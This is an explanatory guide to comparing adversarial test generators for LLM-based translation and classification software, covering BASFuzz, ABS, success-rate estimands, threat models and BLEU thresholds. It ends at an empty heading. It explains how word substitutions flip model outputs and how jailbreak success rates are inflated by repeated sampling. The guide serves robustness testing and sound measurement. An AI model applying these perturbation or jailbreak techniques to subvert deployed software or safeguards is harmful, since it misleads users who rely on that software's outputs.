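# How to compare adversarial test generators for LLM-based language software fairly

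## What a test generator does and what a comparison measures

A test generator for language software is a program that makes small changes to a text until the software processing it gives a wrong answer. Developers run one before release to find out how easily slight rewording makes a translation service or a review classifier go wrong. A generator that automatically produces changed texts in large numbers is also called a fuzzer, after fuzzing, the older practice of testing ordinary programs with malformed input. Researchers rank generators mostly by success rate, which is the share of seed inputs (the original texts a generator starts from) for which the generator finds a version that makes the software fail. In a typical ranking, *BASFuzz* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares a new generator of that name with six others on translation and five on classification.

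### Stable output under small changes

The software is built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In the simplest design, the developer writes a fixed prompt, and the program appends the user's text, sends both to the model and returns the answer. *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses this design (NLP is natural language processing). Its prompt for movie reviews tells the model to act as a classifier and reply only with a label, negative or positive, and a confidence score for each label. The prompt is about 85 words long, and the review comes at the end. Because the model receives the prompt and review as one continuous text, changing a word in either can alter the answer, and the generator may change both.

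In software engineering, robustness means that a system keeps performing its functions under stated conditions. Adversarial robustness is the narrower requirement that the output stay the same when the input changes in small ways that should not affect it, even if someone chooses those changes to do harm. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, replacing "want" with "hope" and "debates" with "discussions" in a financial text changed ChatGPT's classification from negative, with 91% confidence, to positive, with 96%. The BASFuzz paper gives an example of a contract in which a slight rewording led the software to translate a permission to terminate as an obligation to terminate.

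The papers write the task as a search problem:

$$\min_{I' \in C(I)} d(I, I') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(I') \neq F(I)$$

$I$ is the original input, made up of the prompt and the text. $C(I)$ is the set of changed inputs that the rules permit, and $d$ is a distance, such as the share of words replaced. $F$ is the model under test. Several papers in this literature call $F$ the "threat model", but in security work that term means the assumptions about who changes the input, what they may change and what their goal is. Taken literally, the formula specifies the smallest permitted change that alters the output. ABS and BASFuzz, two generators built on it, do something easier. They stop at the first permitted change that counts as a failure, and the experimenters measure its size afterwards.

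A test case pairs the changed input with the seed's expected output. It is valid only if that output is still correct for the changed input. If the change alters the correct answer, a different output is not a failure.

### Four components

In *TextAttack* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues rebuilt 16 published generators in one software library, assembling each from the same four kinds of part. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adopted this division for generators that change words and characters. TextAttack also inspired AORTA, Xiao and colleagues' framework for LLM software, which has the same four parts under slightly different names: goal function, perturbation, constraint and search method.

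The goal function sets the success criterion, which defines the outputs that count as failures, and provides the search signal, a number the generator uses to judge which of two unsuccessful candidates came closer. For classification in AORTA, a candidate succeeds if the model gives any label other than the correct one, and the signal is the model's confidence in the correct label. The model is prompted to write this confidence in its reply, so the signal is generated text.

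Perturbations are the changes a generator may try. AORTA can replace words with synonyms or easily confused words, insert, delete or swap words or characters, translate text into another language and back, and use templates. Many of the results are ungrammatical or have a different meaning, so a generator also needs constraints. A common constraint forbids changes to stop words, which are frequent function words such as "the" and "of". Others require a substitute to be the same part of speech as the original word, or limit the share of words that may change. Perturbations and constraints together define the set $C(I)$ in the formula.

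The search method decides which versions of a sentence to try on the model, and in what order. With ten substitutes for each of twenty words, every word has eleven possible forms, including the original, so the sentence has $11^{20}$, or about $7 \times 10^{20}$, versions. No one can query a model that often, so the search can try only a tiny fraction of them.

Morris and colleagues point out that a generator's parts are easy to separate. Developers can turn a generator for classifiers into one for translation software by writing a new goal function and keeping the perturbation, constraints and search. A generator's name therefore stands for a set of choices.

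### One review, step by step

Replacing one word can change a classifier's output. In a real case from Morris and colleagues, a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model much smaller than today's LLMs, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. The generator TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", and the classifier switched to negative with 100% confidence.

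Now let an LLM take BERT's place and let the generator be ABS, short for adaptive beam search, which Xiao and colleagues published together with AORTA. The scores from here on are made up. ABS joins the prompt and the review and queries the model, which gives "positive" a confidence of 0.99. It then ranks the words by importance. One at a time, it puts a placeholder for an unknown word in the place of each and notes how far the confidence falls. Suppose it falls by 0.37 without "perfect", by 0.06 without "performance" and by 0.02 without "actor". (ABS ranks the words of the prompt in the same way; the example leaves them out.) The published importance score multiplies each drop $d_i$ by a weight:

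$$\text{score}(w_i) = \frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_j e^{d_j}} \cdot d_i$$

Weighting the drops doesn't change the order of the words, so "perfect" still goes first. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so no drop is below −1, and above −1 the product $d\,e^{d}$ always rises with $d$.

ABS takes substitute words from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. Suppose the beam, the list of candidates kept after each round, holds two.

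| Round | Candidate | Confidence in "positive" | What ABS does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawless performance by the actor | 0.95 | drops it |
| 1 | Ideal performance by the actor | 0.81 | drops it |
| 1 | Complete performance by the actor | 0.74 | keeps it |
| 1 | Spotless performance by the actor | 0.58 | keeps it |
| 2 | Spotless functioning by the actor | 0.61 | passes over it |
| 2 | Spotless execution by the actor | 0.55 | passes over it |
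| 2 | Complete functioning by the actor | 0.52 | passes over it |
| 2 | Complete execution by the actor | 0.46 | stops: the label is now "negative" |

A greedy search, which keeps only the best candidate at each step, would have continued with "spotless" and missed the flip. ABS used twelve queries in total: one for the original, three for the ranking and eight for the candidates. Ranking the words of the prompt as well would take up to 85 more. The only constraint in ABS protects stop words, so it doesn't check whether "complete execution by the actor" is still praise.

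Two refinements give ABS its name and some of its strength. It widens the beam when many candidates in a round have lowered the confidence and narrows it when few have. It also stores the best candidate so far and puts it back into the beam if it beats the worst candidate there.

### No crash to observe

Failures are easier to recognize when fuzzing ordinary programs. A malformed file may make a program crash or hang, and a crash is a failure whatever the program is for. An LLM returns fluent text for almost any input, and a wrong label looks like a right one, so someone has to define failure before the search begins.

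Recognizing a failure is fairly easy in classification, because the dataset comes with correct labels and a flipped label is wrong if the test case is valid. The condition $F(I') \neq F(I)$ is useless for translation, where almost any rewording of the source causes some harmless rewording of the result. The experimenter has to decide how bad a translation must be to count as a failure. Xiao and colleagues require a score below 0.2 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1. The generator searches for inputs that meet the chosen threshold, so a different threshold would turn up different "failures" in the same software.

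Generators for LLM software also get less feedback than fuzzers for ordinary programs, many of which record which branches of the code an input reaches and favour inputs that reach new ones. A generator that works through a commercial interface sees only the model's replies, and each reply takes time and often costs money. Some fuzzers prepare all their inputs in advance by fixed rules, and others train a neural network to write them. The BASFuzz paper reports that popular generators that train a neural network took more than 300 minutes to produce a single valid test case on LLM software. Mutation-based fuzzers, including ABS and BASFuzz, instead change a seed repeatedly and use each reply to choose the next change.

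### From small classifiers to LLMs

The first generators in this line targeted models much smaller than LLMs. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler and tested it on BERT and two older kinds of neural network. TextFooler finds the most important words by deleting them, then replaces them with near neighbours that keep the meaning close. PWWS, from the same year, takes synonyms from WordNet and orders the replacements by each word's importance and the effect of replacing it on the classification probability. *LEAP* (Xiao et al., 2023) uses particle swarm optimization, in which a population of candidate texts moves towards the best ones found so far. The same group's first generator for LLMs, ABS, followed in 2024. *ABFS* (Xiao et al., 2025) replaced ABS's beam with a queue of all promising candidates, so the search can return to any of them. In the paper's worked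 example, a greedy search gets stuck at a confidence of 0.714, while the queue leads to 0.497. BASFuzz, also from 2025, returns to beam search and extends the approach from labels to free text.

### How BASFuzz works

BASFuzz joins the prompt and text, excludes stop words, and ranks the remaining words by masking them, much as ABS does. For translation, it uses BLEU to guide the search, aiming for a lower score.

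For each word, BASFuzz collects substitutes from the Open Multilingual Wordnet, which links word networks in dozens of languages, so it can reword a Czech or Russian sentence as well as the English prompt. It accepts synonyms ("render" for "translate"), near-synonyms ("issue" for "error") and words one step up or down the hierarchy of concepts ("transport" or "car" for "vehicle"). Words in the last group are not synonyms, and replacing "vehicle" with "car" changes what a sentence means. BASFuzz then uses an embedding model, which turns words into vectors so that words of similar meaning lie close together, and keeps the ten substitutes closest to the original word.

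The search combines a beam with simulated annealing, a technique that lets a search accept a worse candidate now and then, and less readily as a "temperature" falls, so that it can get out of dead ends. A candidate with a lower BLEU than the original input always passes. One whose BLEU lies $\Delta$ above the original's passes with probability

$$p = e^{-\Delta/T_t}, \qquad T_t = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3\,\ln(1+t)}$$

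where $t$ counts the rounds. Take an original with a BLEU of 0.45 and a candidate with 0.55. At the start the candidate passes with probability 0.90. After ten rounds the temperature is 0.58 and the probability 0.84; after a hundred rounds they are 0.42 and 0.79. For differences of this size the filter turns very little away.

The search then draws the next beam at random from the candidates that passed, using weights that also favour bad translations only mildly. If the weights follow the paper's exponential formula for a neighbouring step, a candidate with a BLEU of 0.2 gets only about one and a half times the weight of a candidate with 0.6. Much of the bias towards bad translations therefore seems to come from elitism, which carries the best candidate so far into the next round with a probability of at least 0.9.

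The beam holds between two and six candidates, depending on the entropy of their scores. Xiao and colleagues treat high entropy as a sign that the candidates differ widely and that the search should spread out. But they compute entropy from each candidate's share of the total score, so it is highest when all candidates score alike. It is 0.69 for two candidates with a BLEU of 0.3 each, and 0.45 for a pair with 0.1 and 0.5. Anyone who rebuilds the generator from the paper alone has to choose between the description and the formula.

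The loop ends when the beam contains a success or the ranked words run out. For classification, BASFuzz uses the same procedure, with confidence in the original label as its signal and a flipped label as success.

### The design of the comparison

The translation texts come from WMT16, a standard collection from a 2016 translation competition, and are translated from Czech, German and Russian into English. The classification texts come from Financial Phrasebank (the sentiment of sentences from financial news), AG's News (the topic of news items) and MR (whether snippets of film reviews are positive or negative). Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters serve as the software under test: Mistral-7B, Phi-4, InternLM2.5-20B, Yi-1.5-34B and Llama-3-70B. Each task has three datasets, so the five models give 15 settings per task. Each experiment uses 1,000 randomly chosen texts, and the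 reported results are averages over six runs.

For translation, the BASFuzz paper compares BASFuzz with ABS, ABFS, MORPHEUS, Seq2Sick, VFA and GreedyFuzz. MORPHEUS changes the inflection of words, such as "goes" to "went". Seq2Sick, in its original form, looks for substitutes that leave none of the original output's words in the new output. The paper describes VFA briefly and not quite consistently, listing it once among fuzzers for language-understanding tasks and once among methods designed mainly for translation, where it adds that VFA also uses an LLM's understanding of meaning. GreedyFuzz is a plain greedy fuzzer built for this comparison. For classification, TextFooler and PWWS replace MORPHEUS, Seq2Sick and VFA.

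BASFuzz shares authors with three of the six methods it is compared with on translation, and with three of the five on classification. The comparison omits LEAP. It includes only methods that need at most 180 minutes per successful test case, and searches that use whole populations of candidates took more than 500 minutes.

The table lists the components of the better-documented generators as their authors or TextAttack describe them. All of these generators also leave stop words unchanged.

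| Generator | Success | Changes | Further constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | label flips | neighbours in an embedding space | word distance, part of speech, sentence similarity | greedy, by word importance |
| PWWS | label flips | WordNet synonyms | none | greedy, by word importance |
| MORPHEUS | low BLEU | inflections | none | greedy |
| Seq2Sick | no word of the output survives | neighbours in an embedding space | none | greedy, by word importance |
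| LEAP | label flips | WordNet synonyms | cap on change rate | particle swarm |
| ABS | label flips | WordNet synonyms | none | beam of varying width |
| ABFS | label flips | WordNet synonyms, filtered by similarity | cap on change rate | best-first with a queue |
| BASFuzz | BLEU below 0.2, or label flips | multilingual synonyms and related words, filtered by embeddings | none | beam with simulated annealing |

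### What goes into a success rate

A generator's success rate depends partly on the model under test. Xiao and colleagues report that TextFooler's success rate on AG's News was 88.5% against BERT and 38.4% against Llama-2-70B. Part of that gap may come from the set-up, since a BERT classifier takes no prompt. Morris and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they kept the generator and dataset the same and changed only the model's training. TextFooler reduced the accuracy of their small sentiment classifier to 2.23%. After they trained the same type of network on TextFooler's output, its accuracy under a new TextFooler attack was 29.63%.

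The choice of dataset affects results in the same way. Averaged over the LLMs in the ABS experiments, PWWS succeeded on 79.4% of texts from Financial Phrasebank, 70.3% from MR and 54.9% from AG's News, which has longer texts.

Morris and colleagues complained in 2020 that attacks are hard to compare directly and fairly because papers often evaluate them on different data samples and models. Using the same texts and models for every attack, as the BASFuzz comparison does, solves that problem, but the attacks can still differ in which changes they are allowed to make. For example, TextFooler and PWWS both search greedily by word importance, but TextFooler has to satisfy three constraints that PWWS does not. If PWWS flips more labels on the same reviews and model, it may have a better way of ordering words, or it may just have been allowed to make changes that TextFooler had to reject.

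## State the claim and the threat model

A table of success rates can seem to support three claims that each need different evidence: that one generator finds more failures than another, that one model is more robust than another, and that a product is safe to release. Xiao and colleagues use the BASFuzz results to make claims about both generators and models. They also recommend BASFuzz for testing before deployment, when someone has to decide whether to release the product.

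### What each claim needs

A claim that generator A finds more failures than generator B requires running both with the same seed inputs, models, permitted changes, success criterion and query budget. How often the failures would occur in daily use doesn't matter for this claim. A developer who wants failing inputs to repair the software can prefer the generator that supplies more of them.

When a generator is used to compare two models, it has to work equally well on both, which is hard to guarantee. A model that reports 99% confidence in every label gives the generator almost no information to guide its search, so the model may look robust only because the search is unguided. The result can also depend on the task. Averaged over the three translation datasets, BASFuzz succeeded on 69% of texts with Phi-4 and 86% with Llama-3-70B. Xiao and colleagues describe Phi-4 as the more robust of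 the two based on translation tests, and credit its newer design and training. In classification, however, BASFuzz succeeded more often with Phi-4 (85%) than with Llama-3-70B (72%).

Whether a product is safe to release depends on how often it will fail on the inputs it actually receives and how much harm those failures do. The test has to cover the whole product, including its prompt and any checks the developer has put around the model. Even then, a low success rate is weak evidence of safety, because the generator may be poor. On AG's News with Yi-1.5-34B, GreedyFuzz succeeded on 2.2% of texts and BASFuzz on 78.2%, so anyone who had run only GreedyFuzz would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

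### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when success rates can be compared. They study AI red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Their main case is jailbreaking, which means altering a harmful request so that the model complies instead of refusing. Their argument applies to test generators with little change.

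They begin with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. That difference is indisputable for the patients in the trial. Claiming that the treatment would do better for other patients requires an inference from the trial to a population, and chance might explain the difference. Calling the treatment superior requires a further judgement, because three-year survival leaves out side effects and cost. The same distinctions apply to two jailbreaking methods with success rates of 0.65 and 0.40.

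In statistics, the quantity in the population is called the estimand, and the number from the trial is an estimate of it. If the researchers had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, the estimands would differ, and enrolling more patients would not make the comparison valid. Chouldechova and colleagues show that published comparisons of jailbreaks compare different estimands, a mistake no reasonable medical study would make.

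In their framework, three things fix the estimand: the success criteria $s$, a distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$, and the conditions $\mathcal{C}$, which cover the constraints, resources and information of the attack. In jailbreaking, a goal is a harmful request. For a test generator, the natural counterpart is a seed input, and the estimand becomes

$$\alpha = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\text{under } \mathcal{C}\text{, the generator finds an } x' \text{ with } s(F(x'), x) = 1\big]$$

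where $F$ is the model under test and $x'$ a changed version of the seed $x$. Nobody observes $\alpha$ directly. Experimenters take a finite sample of seeds in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a judge (a person, metric or model) in place of $s$, and report the share of successes. In the BASFuzz comparison, $\mathcal{D}$ might be all the texts that people submit to translation software, and the sample is 1,000 texts from WMT16. The criterion $s$ might be that the translation misstates the source, and the judge is a BLEU score below 0.2.

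Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that together make rates comparable. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the estimands would be sound evidence for the claim if we knew their exact values. Measurement validity means that the reported rates measure those estimands. A precise definition guarantees neither. For example, one could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

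Running the same procedure twice isn't enough either. If a developer has trained a new model on the test questions, the old test no longer measures the same thing. Sometimes the procedure has to differ. For example, a test for toxic language in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but separate versions for English and French. BASFuzz likewise needs different stop word lists for German and English, and this doesn't make its results unfair.

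These requirements apply only when comparing rates. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as an existence proof, where a single example shows that a failure is possible. A developer who finds one contract whose meaning the software reverses in translation has learned something useful without measuring a rate.

### Rates that measure different things

"Attack success rate" usually means the share of goals that the attacker reaches, not the share of attempts that succeed. A goal may count as reached if one of many attempts succeeds, and the rate then rises with the number of attempts.

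Chouldechova and colleagues found a striking case in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared their own jailbreaking method with an established one and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The new method varied the model's sampling settings. It collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The established method had one response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

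$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

so the new method could have scored very high without making any single response more likely to succeed. A better match would have let the established method try 392 of the 500 altered requests that it goes through during its own search.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, left the success rate for a single response near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. But the rate of at least one success in 49 tries climbed. To see how this can happen, suppose that 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% for a single response and still 20% after 49 tries. If every request instead succeeds a fifth of the time, the single-response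 rate is again 20%, but every request will almost certainly succeed at least once in 49 tries. A higher temperature gave more requests a small chance of success, and over repeated tries more of them succeeded at least once.

This suggests a baseline that is easy to run, which is to submit the unchanged request repeatedly. On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, 50 repetitions at a high temperature gave a success rate of 0.83. When Chu and colleagues evaluated 17 jailbreaking methods, the best reached 0.88 on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most stayed below 0.6. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. Still, if a method can't beat repetition, its success rate is not evidence that its alterations help.

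Test generators have the same problem, since they query the model many times for each seed. If a sentence's translation falls below the BLEU threshold in 2% of samples by chance alone, a generator that tries 150 versions of the sentence has a 95% chance of a "success" even if none of its changes has any effect. Experimenters can check for this by translating the unchanged sentence as many times as the generator translates changed ones. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on a decision model called Jev, uses a noise floor in its scoring to allow for random variation.

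The BASFuzz paper has a different mismatch, because it seems to compare success rates measured on different sets of texts. Xiao and colleagues ran the test cases that BASFuzz had produced for Phi-4 on Llama-3-70B and obtained an average success rate of 87.1%. They point out that this is higher than the 83.1% that MORPHEUS achieved when it searched on Llama-3-70B itself. But the MORPHEUS figure is a share of all the texts in the sample, while the transferred test cases probably come only from texts on which BASFuzz had already succeeded with Phi-4. That would leave out the texts that are hardest to break. The Czech results suggest this happened, because the transferred cases reached 90.0% on Llama-3-70B, while BASFuzz reached only 79.5% when it searched on that model directly.

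Labels do little to reveal such differences. In jailbreaking papers, "Top-1" can mean the share of requests for which at least one attempt works, or the success rate of the single best template applied to every request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their rates ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation. Readers can seldom resolve the ambiguity afterwards, because that takes very detailed logs. It is safest to print the formula, including what counts as one attempt and who or what selects the attempt that goes to the judge.

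Even when the estimands match, a success rate can fail to measure what it should. The 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues used include a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests on political activities, one would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy if a model complied, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety. Judges also make errors, which may favour one model or generator over another.

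### The threat model in the BASFuzz comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues call their combination of success criteria, goals and conditions a probabilistic threat model, using the term in its security sense. In the BASFuzz paper, the section headed "Threat models" lists the five LLMs under test, and Xiao and colleagues use the term in the same way in the ABFS paper. Readers have to gather the assumptions about attackers from other parts of the BASFuzz paper:

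| Question | BASFuzz comparison |
|---|---|
| Who causes the changes? | ordinary users in the introduction, malicious users in the results |
| What may BASFuzz change? | any word of the prompt or the text, except stop words |
| What does BASFuzz see? | translation: the output and a reference translation; classification: the label and its confidence |
| What counts as success? | BLEU below 0.2, or a different label |
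| Which inputs are at stake? | random texts from WMT16, Financial Phrasebank, AG's News and MR |

### Which part of the input may change

BASFuzz changes the prompt and the text together. Xiao and colleagues argue that testing either alone misses failures and can lead to false conclusions. Their argument is reasonable for a user who writes both the prompt and the text in a chat window, since that user might word either differently.

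It fits less well with software whose developer has fixed the prompt. Users of a translation website can't replace "translate" with "render" in an instruction they never see, and neither can an attacker who only submits texts. A failure that depends on such a change shows that the prompt is fragile, which is useful to know before settling on its wording, but it doesn't show how the finished product can go wrong. If a generator reaches a 78% success rate by changing both the prompt and the text, a reader can't work out what the rate would be with the prompt fixed. Experimenters can find out by running the generator three times, changing only the prompt, only the text, and both.

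*JevAdvBench* takes the narrower approach. In its threat model, the attacker writes one part of the input, called the state, and tries to turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

### What the generator can see

A generator with access to a model's internals can compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. HotFlip, which *Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes as a gradient-based method, uses them to choose changes to characters and words. Without gradients, a generator has to try a change and look at the result. If it sees only the label, without a confidence score, every unsuccessful candidate looks the same. Attacks under this restriction are called hard-label attacks and have their own literature. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) cites two, TextHoaxer and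 TextHacker.

Xiao and colleagues describe BASFuzz as a black-box method, which works from inputs and outputs alone. They argue that developers mostly reach LLMs through commercial interfaces that don't expose gradients, and that even open models are so large that using gradients is impractical. But "black-box" covers both generators that use confidence scores and generators that use only labels. In classification, BASFuzz is guided by a confidence score, which a developer can have the model write out during testing. The finished product may show its users only "positive" or "negative", so an outsider would have to work without the score and would probably find fewer failures.

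The translation experiments assume access to even more information, because the BLEU scores that guide the search require a reference translation, which the dataset supplies. An attacker who wanted the software to mistranslate a new contract would first need a good translation of it. These assumptions are reasonable in a developer's test, since a developer should use whatever information is available, but the resulting success rate describes what a well-informed tester can find. A generator that succeeds on 60% of texts using labels alone may be a better model of an outside attacker than one that needs confidence scores to reach 70%.

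### Attackers and ordinary users

In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) distinguish robustness against attackers from operational robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions vary naturally, as when a self-driving car encounters rain or fog.

In the BASFuzz paper, Xiao and colleagues appeal to both accidental and malicious inputs. In the introduction, they write that users may produce harmful rewordings by accident, without an attacker. In the results, they present fluent test cases as a greater threat because malicious users could cause errors with inputs that look almost normal. Both are reasons to care about robustness, but they call for different measurements.

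Stealth can be essential to an attacker, but what it requires depends on who is supposed to be fooled. Someone who tampers with another person's document wants the owner to overlook the changes, so a low change rate helps. Someone who writes a new review to mislead a classifier has no original to stay close to. The review only has to read naturally and say what its author wants to say, however much it differs from any earlier draft. It doesn't matter in either case how rarely people would use the wording by chance, because the attacker will search for it deliberately.

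Ordinary users have nothing to hide. What matters for them is how often they will write something that makes the software fail, and a search for failures doesn't measure this. Imagine two models and texts that each have 200 acceptable rewordings:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with at least one failing rewording | 80% | 40% |
| Failing rewordings for each of those texts | 1 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
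| Failure rate if users choose rewordings at random | 0.4% | 4% |

In a hypothetical comparison, a generator that finds every failure has a success rate of 80% on model X and 40% on model Y, so Y looks twice as robust. But for ordinary users, Y fails ten times as often as X. Both results are correct, so a buyer would need to know whether to expect adversarial or ordinary inputs.

Real users don't choose their wording at random, so estimating how often they encounter failures takes a sample of what they actually write, or rewordings weighted by how common they are. Paul and colleagues, whose method looks for the smallest change that causes a failure, set a related requirement that the changed inputs belong to the situation of use being tested. Low perplexity, which Xiao and colleagues report as a sign of fluency, is poor evidence of real use. It shows that a language model assigns the text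 a high probability, but many probable sentences are never entered into a given product.

### Models and data

Xiao and colleagues test bare LLMs because most software calls a model directly and so inherits much of its robustness. They chose open models so that others can inspect them and repeat the experiments. Those are good reasons, but all five models date from 2024, so BASFuzz's average success rate of 77.7% on translation is not a sound estimate for the models that companies deploy in late 2026.

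There is little reason to expect the ranking of the generators to hold for newer models, even if it lasts longer than their success rates. BASFuzz came first in all 15 translation settings, although it beat MORPHEUS by only about 0.01 percentage points on Russian texts with Mistral-7B. The order below first place changes even among models from the same year. On Czech texts, VFA was the best of the other six generators with Phi-4 and the second worst with Llama-3-70B. Seq2Sick succeeded on 26% of Czech texts with Phi-4 and 74% with Llama-3-70B.

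Some results from 2026 suggest that the older kinds of change may have lost force in some cases. *JevAdvBench* reports that classic edits to the form of a text "barely move" Jev, but Jev is a single specialized model, and the finding may not extend to general-purpose LLMs. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) measures how accurately models, including two from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, classify disguised mathematics problems. The problems are disguised at three levels, by changing the words, the structure or the whole genre of the text.

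| Disguise | GPT-5-Nano | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 93% | 98% |
| Structure | 64% | 98% |
| Genre | 34% | 64% |

Both models received the same inputs, so the table supports a comparison of the models on these disguises, but it can't rank generators. The gap between the models depends heavily on the data. It is 5 points on the easiest set and 34 on the middle one, so testing on only the easiest set would have made the models look nearly equal.

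Comparing datasets raises a similar problem. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against concluding that a model is more vulnerable in one risk area than in another, because one set of requests may be harder. They accept such a comparison if both sets reflect what users really ask, since the rates then show where the product fails more often in practice. By the same reasoning, a higher success rate on Russian than on Czech texts doesn't show that a model handles Russian worse, unless the samples reflect what its users translate.

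The BASFuzz datasets are not samples of that kind. The paper opens with a mistranslated contract, but none of the datasets is a collection of contracts, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their translation tests cover only Indo-European languages. The datasets are also old and public. Xiao and colleagues prefer generating test cases during the test to using fixed collections, partly because such collections may have been in the models' training data. But their seeds come from fixed collections, and WMT16 includes the reference translations. A model that has memorized a reference could reproduce it almost word for word until a changed word in the input disrupts this. The BLEU score would then drop sharply, and the experimenters would record a robustness failure when the model had only stopped reproducing memorized text. Texts written after the models' training avoid this problem, but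 someone has to translate them first to provide references.

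## Define failure once and apply it to every generator

Every comparison needs a rule for which outputs count as failures. In classification, all six generators in the BASFuzz comparison look for label flips, so the same rule suits them all.

### What counts as a label flip

Even this rule leaves some choices open, such as whether every wrong label should count equally. In the ABS experiments, Xiao and colleagues accept any wrong label because they want to find as many defects as possible. On AG's News, which has four topics, changing the label of a story about a chip maker from business to science and technology therefore counts as much as changing it from business to sports, even though many readers would accept either business or science and technology.

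The dataset's labels can also be wrong. In MR, the label depends on the critic's star rating for the film, but the model's input is only a snippet of the review. If the critic liked the film but the snippet is a complaint about its ending, "negative" is a fair answer but counts as an error. Every generator can probably flip the model's prediction on borderline texts like this easily, so they matter more for claims about the model than for a ranking of generators.

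Unreadable replies can distort a ranking. The prompt in the ABS experiments asks for each label followed by its confidence, in a fixed format, and a program extracts the label from the reply. ABS and BASFuzz may also change the words in the prompt that define this format. If "negative" becomes "damaging" there, the model may well reply "damaging", and a program searching for "negative" won't find it. A program that treats a missing label as a changed one would record a flip even though the model classified the review correctly. Generators that often change the prompt would be credited with more of these false successes than generators that mostly change the review. It is safer to count unreadable replies and refusals as a separate category and report its size for each generator.

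### A BLEU score below 0.2

Translation has no labels to flip, and Xiao and colleagues took their BLEU threshold of 0.2 from earlier work on testing translation software. BLEU checks how many of the output's words, and how many of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in a reference translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \ln P_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

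$P_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that match the reference, counting each sequence at most as many times as it appears in the reference. BP is a penalty for outputs that are too short. $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the output and the reference.

Suppose the reference is "the tenant may terminate the contract" and the output is "the renter can end the contract". Both have six words, so there is no length penalty. Three of the output's six words match ("the" twice, and "contract"), as does one of its five two-word sequences ("the contract"). None of its three-word or four-word sequences match. The formula amounts to taking the fourth root of the product of these four shares, so a single zero makes the whole score 0. The experimenters would therefore record a failure even though the output is an acceptable translation.

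Software that scores single sentences can reduce this problem with smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers. NLTK, a Python library for language processing, returns 0 by default but offers several smoothing methods, which Lee, Li and colleagues describe in *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*. The table shows scores from three of these methods for the paraphrase and for "the tenant must terminate the contract". The second output turns a permission into an obligation, the same error as in the BASFuzz paper's opening example.

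| Smoothing | "the renter can end the contract" | "the tenant must terminate the contract" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (failure) | 0 (failure) |
| Replace zero counts with 0.1 | 0.10 (failure) | 0.25 (no failure) |
| Add 1 to all counts for sequences of two or more words | 0.30 (no failure) | 0.49 (no failure) |
| Replace the first zero count with 1/2, the next with 1/4 | 0.18 (failure) | 0.38 (no failure) |

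No row flags the mistranslation and accepts the paraphrase, and two rows do the reverse. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because the mistranslation never scores lower than the paraphrase.

In a longer sentence, the same error has much less effect on the score. Suppose the reference and the output with "must" both continue "at the end of each month". The output shares 11 of its 12 words with the reference, along with 9 of 11 two-word sequences, 7 of 10 three-word sequences and 6 of 9 four-word sequences. It scores 0.77 without smoothing. A generator that caused the kind of error the BASFuzz paper warns about would get no credit for it.

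Counting characters instead of words doesn't solve the problem. TextAttack also has a goal function for translation based on Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The version with "must" is three edits from the reference, while the harmless paraphrase is thirteen edits from it.

A fixed threshold also ignores the quality of the original translation. A fall from 0.21 to 0.19 counts as a success, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.25 doesn't. Good translations often start fairly close to the threshold, because a sentence can be translated in many ways and the reference contains only one. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, used the official settings to score a system from the 2017 WMT translation competition. On the scale used here, the system scored 0.27 from Czech into English,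 0.33 from German and 0.37 from Russian. Individual sentences vary a lot around these whole-test-set scores, so many probably score below 0.2 before a generator changes anything.

### The settings behind a BLEU score

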